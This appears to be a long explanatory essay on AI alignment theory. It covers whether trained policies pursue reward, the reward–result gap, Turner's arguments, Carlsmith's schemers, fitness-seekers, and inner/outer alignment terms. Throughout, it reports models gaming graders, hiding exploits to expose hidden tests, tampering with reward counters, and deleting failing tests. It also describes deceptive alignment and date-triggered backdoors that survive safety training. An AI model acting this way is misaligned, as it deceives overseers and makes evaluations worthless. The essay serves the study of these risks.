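The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 comes closest to showing cause and effect. Anthropic's researchers found that the model represents easily exploited environments differently from others, and that this difference grows during training. When they suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Passages that a reader quoted under the post by Højmark and colleagues make this less alarming. The model's grader awareness usually seemed to be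 a passive belief that someone would grade the work. Suppressing it mainly reduced habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and led to no serious increase in misbehaviour. The representation was also less active in deployment than in training. Making the training tasks look more like deployment changed some of the same habits but reduced grader awareness only modestly, so something other than awareness must also have contributed.

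In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary on OpenAI's alignment blog, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe the Anthropic findings as evidence of grader awareness, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking. What a model writes about graders is also an imperfect guide to reward-seeking. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late snapshots of o3 both reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts. In the experiments with invented documents, however, the late snapshot responded much more strongly to the grader's preferences.

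Behaviour that targets a grader can also have either kind of cause. In June 2026, METR, an organization that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. A model could learn this behaviour from training that rewarded such exploits, or it could extend a habit of pleasing graders to a test it had never seen. Determining which happened would require a record of what its training had rewarded.

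## Should a trained policy be expected to optimize its reward at all?

The definition of reinforcement learning doesn't settle whether a trained policy will pursue reward. The word "gap" implies that a policy normally optimizes its reward and that something has gone wrong when it doesn't. The standard textbook encourages this view by describing reinforcement learning as learning how to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against this assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), where he described reward as a signal that strengthens whatever computation came before it.

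### One update, worked through

Policy gradient, the basic form of the training discussed here, changes each parameter θ after a run as follows:

change in θ = learning rate × sum over steps of (return from that step on × slope of log P(action taken) in θ)

The slope is positive if raising θ would make the action more likely. Training therefore reinforces each action in proportion to the return that follows it (Redwood Research, *Fitness-Seekers*, 2026).

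Suppose the agent in the corridor has only three weights, *b*, *c* and *g*. Its tendency to step right is

h = b + c × coin + g × forecast

and it steps right with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ʰ). The input "coin" is 1 if the coin lies to the right and −1 if it lies to the left. The input "forecast" is the agent's own prediction about reward. It is 1 if the agent expects reward from going right, −1 if it expects reward from going left, and 0 if it has no concept of reward. The weight *b* has no input, so it amounts to a plain habit of going right.

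All three weights start at 0, so the agent steps right half the time. In one run it steps right twice and collects the coin's 10 points. Without discounting, the return from each step is 10. For a step to the right, the slope for each weight is that weight's input times the probability of stepping left (0.5). With a learning rate of 0.1, each step adds 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5 to every weight whose input is 1, and the two steps together add 1.

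| | Agent without a concept of reward | Agent with one |
|---|---|---|
| Change in *b* (habit) | +1 | +1 |
| Change in *c* (coin) | +1 | +1 |
| Change in *g* (forecast) | 0 | +1 |
| Chance of stepping right afterwards | 88% | 95% |

The 10 points enter the calculation only as a multiplier. A reward of 20 would have doubled the changes, and a reward of 0 would have produced none. No weight stores the reward, and the agent doesn't need to represent it. The update strengthens everything that was active when the agent stepped right, whether or not it helped the agent score.

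If the experimenter moves the coin to cell 0, the agent without a concept of reward steps right half the time at its starting cell, because its habit of stepping right and its tendency to step toward the coin cancel out. The other agent steps right only 27% of the time if it correctly predicts that the reward is on the left.

Suppose instead that the agent without a concept of reward had begun with *b* at 1. In training the coin is always on the right, so every update changes *b* and *c* by the same amount, and *b* stays 1 greater than *c* however long training lasts. When the coin is on the left, this agent will still step right 73% of the time, even though every reward it received was correct and every update worked as designed.

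### Turner's argument

Turner's essay applies the same reasoning to more capable agents. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each reward updates the robot, strengthening the computations that led to the reward, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. Later the robot learns that the button causes these updates. Turner asks why it would then want to seize the button, when training has never reinforced trying to get the button pressed. A robot that wants trash in bins has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would make it care about buttons, and less trash would reach the bin.

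Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. He rejects two general reasons to expect such agents. The first is that some learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy. But these proofs assume that the agent tries everything, however harmful, which no real agent does. The second is that training selects for high reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that want to maximize it. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for any proxy that always accompanies it.

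Turner also claims that a reward function is not a statement of what its designers want. Shaping rewards and the novelty reward that Singh and colleagues gave their simulated bird are good examples. Turner concludes that researchers should ask which kinds of thinking a given reward will build up in the agent, instead of looking for a reward that would be safe to maximize.

Turner's argument undermines the assumption behind the word "gap" more than the 2018 definition. Leike and colleagues asked which reward a policy *seems* to be optimizing. An agent that always heads for coins but has no concept of reward seems to optimize the coin reward perfectly, so by their definition it has no gap. But if Turner is right, the absence of a gap needs explaining as much as a gap does. "Risks from Learned Optimization" had assumed this picture of training all along, according to one of its co-authors, who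 replied to Turner that calling the reward an "objective" was only a choice of words.

### Agents that look up the reward

The argument doesn't apply to an agent that uses its reward function to choose each action. Such an agent predicts the results of several possible actions, scores each result with the reward function, and takes the action with the highest score. Singh and colleagues' bird planned in this way, as does the theoretical agent AIXI. Replacing the reward function changes such an agent's behaviour at once, whereas a policy-gradient agent would behave as before until its next update.

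Turner accepts this. He restricted his claim to methods that train a policy directly, without planning, and he suspects that the relevant factor is how much of an agent's computation is search when it acts. People disagree about how many systems his claim still covers. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) reports that the pseudonymous writer gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of algorithms, and it calls for proofs or experiments that would show which ones. *Two notions of a goal* (2025) distinguishes the optimization that happens while an agent learns from the optimization the agent does when it acts. After training ends, only the second continues, but in a system that keeps learning while in use, both happen at once.

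A planner with a correct reward function has no reward–result gap, apart from the limits of its search. If the planner uses a learned reward model instead, it is exposed to every error in that model, because it can find situations it has never tried that the model wrongly scores highly.

Language models fall between the two cases. Developers train them with policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, in which the reward only scales the gradient updates. But a model that reasons in writing can consider what its grader will accept and choose its answer accordingly. It then plans with its own beliefs about the reward rather than the reward function itself.

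### Does selection favour policies that track the score?

Several researchers replied to Turner that a policy which understands its situation and aims at reward will tend to earn more reward than one that aims at the task, so training will gradually favour it. The strength of this argument depends on whether the reward is correct. Suppose a grader is wrong on 3% of tasks, where it rejects honest solutions and accepts a trick. A policy that solves every task honestly earns 0.97 on average, and one that works out what the grader accepts earns 1. In the mixture formula of Barzdukas and colleagues, if each policy starts with half the weight, the score of the grader-tracking policy rises at a rate of 0.5 × (1 − 0.985) = 0.0075 and the other's falls at the same rate. This pressure is slight, but it always favours the same policy, so it accumulates over long training. With a perfect grader, both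 policies earn 1 and the pressure is zero.

When the reward is correct, as the reward–result gap assumes, selection gives no reason to expect a policy to seek reward rather than pursue the task itself. Knowing how a grader judges answers might still help a model interpret vague instructions. Even with a faulty grader, training can't favour a trick that the policy never tries, which limits selection for reward-seeking.

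Researchers also apply selection pressure by keeping the training methods that reach high scores and dropping the rest. In the discussion under *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* (2023), one participant thought this pressure was probably too weak to produce policies that have reward as a goal.

Turner had also argued that reward-seeking was unlikely because an agent early in training has not learned about reward, so it has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. He has withdrawn this argument for language models, which learn about reward and reinforcement learning from text before their own reinforcement learning begins. In the three-weight example, a language model corresponds to the agent with a nonzero forecast, so *g* can grow from the first update.

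### Four models with the same score

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks what goals a capable model might have if it performs well in training. He distinguishes four types of model, using the example of one rewarded for collecting gold coins. An "episode" here means the period over which training actually pushes the model to optimize.

- A *training saint* wants what the reward is for, which is gold coins.
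- A *misgeneralized* model wants something else that went along with the reward, such as anything made of gold.
- A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* wants a high score in the current episode for its own sake.
- A *schemer* wants power later, for itself or other AI systems, and scores well in training as a means to that.

If coins are the only gold objects in training, all four types of model collect coins and can earn exactly the same reward. But their rewards could differ, since schemers have to do extra reasoning about why scoring well serves their purpose, and Carlsmith thinks this could reduce their reward somewhat. A real model may also mix several of these motives.

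The types behave differently when the situation changes. The table adds two tests, one in which a gold cupcake is easier to reach than the coin and one in which the model could edit the counter that records its score.

| Type | Coin or gold cupcake | Coin or edited counter | Gap under the 2018 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training saint | Coin | Coin | No |
| Misgeneralized model | Cupcake | Coin | Yes |
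| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | Coin | Edited counter | No, until it can tamper |
| Schemer | Coin, if it expects grading | Whichever helps it gain power later | Yes |

The schemer has a reward–result gap because the 2018 definition covers the whole policy, including what it would do if it had a safe chance to take power. Someone who saw only its behaviour in training would conclude that it pursues coins.

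Carlsmith's gut estimate is that scheming has about a 25% probability if developers use standard methods and long, varied real-world tasks to train a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans and aware of its situation. His main reason for concern is that a great many goals would give a model reason to score well now in order to gain power later, while few non-scheming goals lead to good training scores. On the other hand, before the model understands its situation, training penalizes long-term goals whenever they reduce its reward. Scheming may also fail to serve the model's goals, for example if training keeps changing them even while the model scores well. These considerations overlap with the conditions that Hubinger and colleagues set out for deceptive alignment.

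### Closing the gap with the wrong kind of model

The reward-on-the-episode seeker is an awkward case for the 2018 agenda. Leike and colleagues hoped that people could learn what an agent is optimizing for by understanding its reward function. That would work for this model, at least while it cannot interfere with the scoring, and by the definition the model is as good as the training saint.

But a policy that seeks reward may still be unwanted, because it can go wrong wherever the grader is mistaken or absent. Højmark and colleagues add that such a policy will try to do well on tests of its alignment, so a good result no longer distinguishes it from a model that can be trusted. Training against its bad behaviour may only teach it more about what graders reward. In one of their examples, a late snapshot of o3 was asked for a random odd number, alongside seemingly stray metadata about a grader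 that rewards even outputs. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

Whether a model that tampers with its reward is optimizing *r* depends on how *r* is defined. A model that edits its coin counter gains nothing if *r* is the function that gives points for coins, but it optimizes *r* perfectly if *r* is whatever number the training process records. Leike and colleagues define *r* as a reward model, which fits the first definition. Carlsmith writes in *Why focus on schemers in particular* that reward-seekers would plausibly try to take control of the reward process if this brought them more reward in the episode. He adds that any of the four types of model can be dangerous, even a training saint, which is misaligned if its designers rewarded the wrong thing.

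Reward-seekers may at least be easier to catch than schemers. Redwood Research describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training inside an isolated container. A model that cares only about reward in the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if it understands that the developers may then not deploy it. A schemer would decline so as not to lose its chance of gaining influence. The test works only if the model believes the offer, though, and training the model to pass these tests might only teach it to distrust the offers.

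### Which motives survive selection?

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a more general account, the behavioural selection model. It starts from a diagram of causes and effects that runs from a model's actions in training, through reward, to which patterns of reasoning influence the model's behaviour once it is deployed. The question is then which patterns, through their own actions in training, do most to keep themselves in the model. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen's later restatement, gives three main answers:

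- *Fitness-seekers* want to be selected, or want something that closely precedes selection, such as reward.
- *Schemers* want something that selection makes possible, usually long-term power.
- *Kludges* are collections of narrower aims that together fit the training tasks, such as special-casing tests and flattering users.

At their best, all three behave identically in training, and each would exploit a faulty reward whenever it could. Researchers therefore learn little about models' motives from the fact that so many cheat on tests. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can cheat from a narrow habit, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about reward. If the reward is correct, a model that wants the intended result would do equally well.

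Selection alone can't distinguish between candidates that score the same, so the account also needs some idea of which ones training is more likely to produce. One reason to expect fitness-seekers, according to Redwood Research, is that a single goal that applies to every task gets reinforced on every task, while each part of a kludge gets reinforced only where it is useful. A schemer's goal applies everywhere too, but the schemer also has the thought that it should seek selection only as long as this serves its real goal. Training never requires that thought, so it may fade, leaving a fitness-seeker. Redwood Research finds this story plausible but is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

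On this account, reward may also be the wrong target to look for. Suppose the discount is 0.9 and an agent can have 1 point now or 1.2 points two steps later. The later points add only 1.2 × 0.81 = 0.97 to the discounted return, so training reinforces taking 1 point now, even though waiting gives a higher total reward. Training would then slightly favor a model that pursues the highest return on each action over one that pursues the highest total reward. For most language models the distinction disappears, because the reward comes once at the end and every action has the same return.

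Another variant would give up reward to gain influence over the deployed model. Redwood Research worries that developers could produce this kind by accident. If developers detect reward-seekers and train against whatever revealed them, they may be left with a model whose aims are harder to detect.

### Positions in 2025 and 2026

By December 2025, language models had become known for cheating on tests, and many readers thought this refuted Turner. He replied in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* that hard-coding the answers to unit tests is an unintended way of doing a task, whereas his claim was about models that pursue the reward signal for its own sake. He cited an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead a model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. The model rewrote it in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

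He also said that he now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. Language models learn about reward before reinforcement learning starts, and they are trained on many stories in which clever AI systems pursue it, which they may come to imitate. He thinks developers could easily train a model to put reward first, but he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce such a model on its own. To prove him wrong, a model would have to choose reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and try to influence the reward signal itself.

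Rewriting a reward function is an extreme test, because a model could choose every action in expectation of a high score and never touch the scoring code. Turner acknowledged that no experiment had yet isolated this milder form of reward optimization. Seven months later, Højmark and colleagues came close by changing o3's beliefs about its grader. Their results make it hard to argue that reinforcement learning leaves models indifferent to graders' preferences. The results don't meet Turner's conditions, though, because the o3 snapshots followed the grader's supposed preferences without tampering with anything.

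Some replies to Turner's 2025 post take a middle position. One argues that models like o3 want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what people intend, but would probably not short-circuit their reward if they could. Another argues that literal reward-seeking is quite plausible, since many people would stimulate their own reward system directly if they could do so reliably. A third objects that a model would first have to stumble on a way to overwrite its reward during training, which is very unlikely in a well-built system. According to the same exchange, developers who were confident that a model optimized its reward could stop worrying that it had learned some other objective and concentrate on making the reward correct and protecting it from tampering.

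Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* observes that current models' misbehaviour is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking, and considers fitness-seekers in many ways notably safer than schemers. In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, Anders and Alex consider models that seek reward within the episode the most likely kind, because reinforcement learning favours them. They give moderate odds to models that want reward beyond the episode and score well to protect that goal.

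Both forecasts rest mainly on what training selects for, but Mallen warns in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* that this may not be the main influence on a model's aims. Much of what people want comes from culture, not from what helped their distant ancestors survive. Future models that remember, communicate with each other and reflect on their aims could likewise change those aims after training, which the selection model leaves out.

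## What does each account explain, and what does it miss?

Fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges all score well in training, so the behavioural selection model doesn't apply to a policy that trained badly. The three older accounts (the reward–result gap, mesa-optimization and goal misgeneralization) also cover different sets of failures. Five cases from earlier sections show where they differ:

- An agent stays in a room that pays a little and never opens the door to a better one.
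- The CoinRun agent runs past the coin to the end of the level.
- The agent that visits coloured spheres gets stuck when researchers flip its view upside down.
- A deceptively aligned model behaves perfectly in training so that it can keep a different objective.
- A reward-seeking model does whatever it believes its grader rewards.

| Case | Reward–result gap | Mesa-optimization | Goal misgeneralization |
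|---|---|---|---|
| Never explores | Covered. Cause: too little exploration. Remedy: a reshaped reward or a better learning algorithm | Not covered | Not covered, because the failure needs no change of situation |
| CoinRun agent | Covered. Cause: changed levels. Remedy: adversarial training, uncertainty estimates or a better inductive bias | Covered only if the network searches. Cause: a proxy objective. Remedy: training data that separate the proxy from the reward | Covered. Cause: two goals fit the feedback. Remedy: moving the coin in some training levels |
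| Flipped view | Covered. Cause: changed inputs. Remedy: training on such inputs | Not covered | Excluded as capability misgeneralization |
| Deceptive model | Covered, with no cause that fits and no specific remedy | Covered. Cause: a lasting objective and knowledge of training. Remedy: correcting the objective early, or limiting it to the current episode | Covered once the model acts on its own goal. Cause: as for CoinRun. Remedy: more varied training, which the model may also pass |
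| Reward-seeking model | No gap, unless the model tampers with its score and "reward" means the task | Covered if the network searches and "reward" means the task. Cause: approval is a proxy for the task | Covered where the grader later errs. Cause: "do the task" and "please the grader" fit the same feedback. Remedy: correct feedback on cases that separate them |

### Gains and losses

The 2018 definition covers so many cases because it requires only that the policy's behaviour fit some reward other than the one that trained it. The policy need not be competent, run a search or meet a new situation. The definition also compares the policy with the reward model, which engineers can run on any behaviour to estimate regret from its scores, whereas they can only infer what goals a network has, if it has any. A developer who measures high regret knows that something is wrong, even without a theory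 of what it is.

The drawback is that the term "reward–result gap" covers both incompetence and wrong goals. The sphere agent has a gap both when it gets stuck and when it follows a bot to the wrong spheres, but only following the bot made it do far worse than random movement. An engineer who knows only that there is a gap can't tell whether to train for longer or to change the training situations. The definition includes the deceptive model too, but the list of causes that Leike and colleagues gave would not lead anyone to look for one, because every cause on it either makes a policy perform badly or changes its inputs, and none gives a policy a reason to perform well.

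Mesa-optimization offers a reason for a model to earn full reward while holding a different objective, which is to keep that objective from being trained away. The account also predicts that the behaviour should change once the model expects no more correction. That requires the model to distinguish training from use. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) asked GPT-4 whether various news articles could have been in its pretraining data, and it classified all of them correctly. Even without explicit dates, it picked up on clues such as a person having a different job. They point out that this tests only whether a model recognizes text from outside pretraining, which is not the same as recognizing a test.

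Ngo and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and others, who trained language models to behave well in training and badly in deployment, using the calendar date to tell the two apart. In the largest models, the behaviour often survived later safety training. This supports the claim that training may fail to remove deceptive behaviour, but it doesn't show that such behaviour would arise unintentionally, because the researchers deliberately trained the models to behave this way.

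The mesa-optimization account is limited because it applies only to systems that search internally. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), Hubinger confirmed to a reader that he meant a system that literally implements a search. He would probably count humans, though not as central examples, and probably not a collection of rules of thumb unless the rules guide some planning process. So the account can classify two agents differently even if they behave identically everywhere, and nobody knows whether the CoinRun agent is a mesa-optimizer.

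Ngo and colleagues use a looser definition. They say that a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to favoured outcomes. The goals and predictions can be implicit in the network's weights. They don't claim that current networks do this to any particular extent, only that it will become much more common, because planning is an efficient way to use limited data. They do cite one finding that comes close to the strict definition. Von Oswald and colleagues reverse-engineered small pieces of sequence modelling in transformers, the type of network behind language models, and found an internal objective and a simple optimization algorithm that solved for it. The objective was to fit the sequence the model was given, which is far from a lasting aim in the world.

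Goal misgeneralization is the easiest of the three accounts to test, because researchers can change one feature of the environment and watch where the policy goes, without looking inside the network. But by definition it leaves out the agent that never opens the door and the agent that gets stuck, which may be the more common failures in ordinary engineering. It also explains little about behaviour during training, since any two policies that earn the same training reward count as equally consistent with the intended goal.

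That makes the account weaker for the deceptive model. The definition fits, because such a model competently pursues an unintended goal after a change. But the relevant change is that the model comes to believe nobody will correct it any more. A researcher can move a coin directly, but staging an unsupervised situation works only if the model believes it. A model that sees through the staging will behave as it did in training.

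### Does better optimization narrow the gap?

The practical difference between the accounts is clearest when engineers improve the optimization. If a policy trained badly, making it more skilled fixes the problem. Expert demonstrations helped the Atari agents make progress in games where they had earned no reward. If changed inputs were the only cause missing from the 2018 list, progress in reinforcement learning alone would close most of the gap.

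Ngo and colleagues consider a policy that plans with two learned models. A transition model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a reward model scores the predicted states. They argue that improving a poor transition model reduces the policy's blunders, but that if the reward model is biased, the same improvement makes the policy plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

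In the corridor, the coin is in cell 4 during training. Afterwards the coin is in cell 0, and cell 4 contains a trap that deducts 10 points and ends the episode. One policy heads for the coin and another heads for cell 4. Each steps toward its target with some probability and otherwise steps away, so at 50% both move at random.

| Chance that a step goes as aimed | Return in training, either policy | Return after the change, aiming for the coin | Return after the change, aiming for cell 4 |
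|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.53 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 9.27 | 8.53 | −8.53 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | −10 |

More skill raises the training return of both policies by the same amount, so the training record can't show which of them is improving. After the change, the same skill raises one policy's return by 10 points and lowers the other's by 10. The size of the loss depends on what is in the wrong place the policy goes to. In the earlier corridor, which had no trap, the right-goer did only slightly worse than the random walker.

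If the planner learned its reward model by predicting a correct training reward, a slight bias in that model produces a reward–result gap. If engineers trained the reward model on human feedback and gave it to the planner, the same bias is an error in the reward, and exploiting it is reward hacking. A better transition model does the same damage in both cases.

Better optimization can still help with a wrong goal if pursuing that goal reduces reward in training. When one training episode in a hundred has the coin in cell 0, the right-goer's regret is 0.1, so a training process that always gets within 0.05 of the best return can't produce that policy. When a proxy matches the reward perfectly in training, as in CoinRun, better optimization adds skill but doesn't affect which goal is learned.

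Ngo and colleagues also claim that greater scale won't guarantee good goals. A very capable model may understand what its developers wanted, but training determines its goals by selecting for low error and for whatever the inductive biases favour. As evidence they cite studies in which more capable models did worse at the intended task because they did better at the specified one. But those studies involve faulty specifications, so they support the claim in cases of reward hacking, not when the reward is correct.

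Ngo and colleagues argue that even when the reward is correct, a policy could learn proxies that survive varied training. Many real tasks require resources, such as money or computing power, so training on a wide range of tasks could reinforce acquiring resources in nearly all of them. Moving the coin in a few levels worked because coins can be anywhere. It is harder to find realistic tasks in which having more resources is a disadvantage, so the same fix may not be available. This is a conjecture, and Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that many of their concepts remain abstract and informal.

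Inductive bias may also favour the intended goal. InstructGPT was trained to follow instructions in English and then followed them in French too, possibly because "follow instructions" is easier for a network to represent than "follow instructions in English". Ngo and colleagues use this example to argue that models will learn goals with a broad scope. But the same preference for fewer restrictions would also extend an unintended goal to longer periods and unfamiliar situations.

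A policy may learn several goals at once, and good ones might restrain bad ones. Ngo and colleagues doubt that this restraint would hold for a strong planner. In their example, a policy wants to make money and to be honest, but its idea of honesty differs slightly from ours. Suppose one profitable strategy in a thousand is honest by the policy's standard but not by ours. A policy that considers 10 strategies has about a 1% chance of finding at least one of these, and a policy that considers 1,000 has about a 63% chance. If dishonest strategies tend to be more profitable, the better planner will use them more often, even though its goals are the same.

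The remedies they list for goal misgeneralization therefore target the goal, not skill. One is to look for inputs that provoke misbehaviour and train against it. They cite work in which people wrote such inputs and made one kind of unwanted text extremely rare. Another remedy is interpretability research, which tries to find the concepts a network uses, in the long-term hope of detecting and changing a bad goal before anyone deploys the model.

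### The dispute over "inner" and "outer"

Hubinger's 2020 post tried to fix the vocabulary by stating which conditions imply which others:

- Outer alignment and objective robustness together imply intent alignment.
- Intent alignment and capability robustness together imply that the system does nothing people would judge bad or dangerous.
- Inner alignment implies objective robustness, but the term applies only to mesa-optimizers.

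Objective robustness here means that the objective a system appears to pursue matches its training objective. Capability robustness means that the system pursues its apparent objective well, including in new situations. Having both is nearly equivalent to having no reward–result gap. The CoinRun agent lacks objective robustness, and the agent with the flipped view lacks capability robustness. Deceptive alignment is a failure of inner alignment if deception requires search, and otherwise a failure of objective robustness.

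Readers of the post had trouble with the definitions behind this tidy scheme. One pointed out that it relies on "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning, because the definition of the behavioural objective does. Another, summarizing the post for a newsletter, expected performance to rise smoothly with more data and computing power, with no clear divide between capabilities and objectives. Hubinger defined outer alignment by what models would do if they performed optimally on every input they ever received, including after training. When pressed, he agreed that the original reward may not be well defined over the whole world, and that outer alignment "starts breaking down as a concept" in those cases.

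It can be hard to label a particular failure as inner or outer. Suppose a newspaper rewards a writing system each time an editor approves one of its articles. In training, every approval is deserved, but once in use the system starts bribing editors to approve bad articles. If the training objective was an article's quality as an honest editor would judge it, the system is pursuing something else and the failure is inner. If the objective was approval, however obtained, the system is pursuing exactly that and the failure is outer. The training record doesn't show which objective was the real one, because nobody bribed an editor in training. It also seems odd for the label to depend on the reward a bribed editor would have given, since that reward never affected the system. CoinRun doesn't have this problem, because a program computes the reward and everyone agrees what it would have given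 for a coin in a different place.

One account looks only at the feedback the system actually received. It calls a failure outer if that feedback was wrong and inner if it was right. This distinction is useful because the two kinds of failure have different remedies. Engineers correct wrong feedback, but vary the training if the feedback was right. However, the classification depends on what counts as right. For example, a system might write a good article only to win trust, get an editor's approval, and later betray that trust. If the standard covers only the article, the approval was correct and the betrayal is an inner failure. If it also covers the system's reasons, the approval was a mistake and the betrayal is an outer failure. The researchers who trained a model on honest programs with suspect reasoning faced the same question about what the standard should cover.

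*"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* draws the line differently: if training optimized successfully, any failure to carry over from the training environment to a new one is an outer failure. From the point of view of genetic fitness, it classes birth control as an outer failure and masturbation as an inner one. On this view, the CoinRun agent's failure is outer because the agent did nearly as well as possible in training, though most researchers treat it as a standard inner failure. This makes sense if the training environment is part of the objective, as it is in the broad sense of "specification".

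Turner makes a more basic objection in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022). He argues against the plan the labels suggest, which is to write down an objective that captures what people want, train on it, and get the system to care about that objective and nothing else. Turner thinks the first step is extremely hard. He is 95% confident that any such objective will have inputs that score highly for reasons unrelated to what people wanted, because there are so many possible plans and a very capable system would search through them. He adds that nobody has found an objective that is safe to maximize, even for a task as modest as copying one strawberry and then doing nothing else.

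Turner thinks the last step is also a mistake, even when it succeeds. A system that optimizes only for how many diamonds an evaluator expects from a plan isn't optimizing for diamonds, and it will look for plans that fool the evaluator. The designers then have to build an evaluator that can withstand a system they trained to fool it. Turner prefers to treat the reward as a tool for shaping the network rather than as its target, so the reward doesn't have to resemble the goal they want the network to have.

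If Turner is right, closing the reward–result gap completely would sometimes be the wrong goal, as Carlsmith's reward-on-the-episode seeker already suggested. But his alternative requires developers to predict what a given training process will make a system care about, and the goal misgeneralization experiments show that this is hard even for a small game agent.

The main defence of the labels is that they describe plans, not failures. In an interview that Turner quotes, Paul Christiano says he doesn't think one can look at a system and say which part is outer alignment and which is inner. He uses the words for a two-step strategy of developing an objective that captures what people want and then building a system that has internalized it. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* defends the same use with more careful definitions. It defines outer alignment as a way of providing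 reward such that things would go well enough if this particular AI maximized it to the best of its abilities, and inner alignment as a process that makes the AI robustly try to maximize that reward, including in novel circumstances.

Limiting the requirement to a particular AI answers part of Turner's objection, since the reward only has to withstand optimization by that system, with its current access and abilities, rather than unlimited optimization. But a system that satisfies the inner half of the plan is the reward-seeking model from the table, so the plan is only as safe as the reward. Developers would need to check the reward again whenever they make the system more capable or give it new tools.

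### Current usage

By 2025, several prominent documents had settled on a pair of terms that avoids "inner" and "outer". Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) names two sources of misalignment, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls the first "goal misspecification" and keeps "goal misgeneralization", which it describes as related to inner misalignment. Both papers note that the two problems can occur together.

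Neither pair of terms covers weak optimization. This is understandable in a discussion of dangerous AI, where the worry is a capable system with the wrong aim. DeepMind groups risks by features such as which actor, if any, has bad intent, so that the risks in each group have similar remedies, and a policy that never learned to explore doesn't belong with a scheming one. But someone who knows only these terms could attribute any failure under a correct reward to a wrong goal, when the system may just have trained badly.

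Sources also draw the boundary between the two terms differently. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says reward tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization, whereas Leike and colleagues classed it as reward hacking. Ngo and colleagues give a reason for the newer view. Even if the reward is correct, a policy can learn to aim at the mechanism that delivers it, such as the number a supervisor records, because interfering with that mechanism would produce a high score under any reward function.

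Courses still use the older labels. MIT's *Week 3: Inner Alignment*, a session of an AI safety course, groups mesa-optimization, goal misgeneralization and deceptive alignment under that one heading. It defines inner alignment as whether a model's goals match its training objective, which is broader than Hubinger's definition because it doesn't mention search. Some researchers prefer "malgeneralization" to "misgeneralization", because the latter suggests that the system has made a mistake by its own standards.

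Work on language models in 2026 has mostly added terms for a model's goals, such as "reward-seeking", "fitness-seeking" and "scheming". These are more specific than "goal misgeneralization", and they apply whether or not the training reward was correct. The term "reward hacking" has become looser. Mishra and colleagues applied it to a correct reward, and many people use it for any cheating by a chatbot, even in everyday use, when nothing is computing a reward. Some researchers would keep "reward hacking" for training and use "specification gaming" when a deployed model meets the letter of a request in an unintended way. Neither term would then cover a deployed model that deletes a failing test after a user has told it not to cheat, because the model hasn't met the letter of the request.
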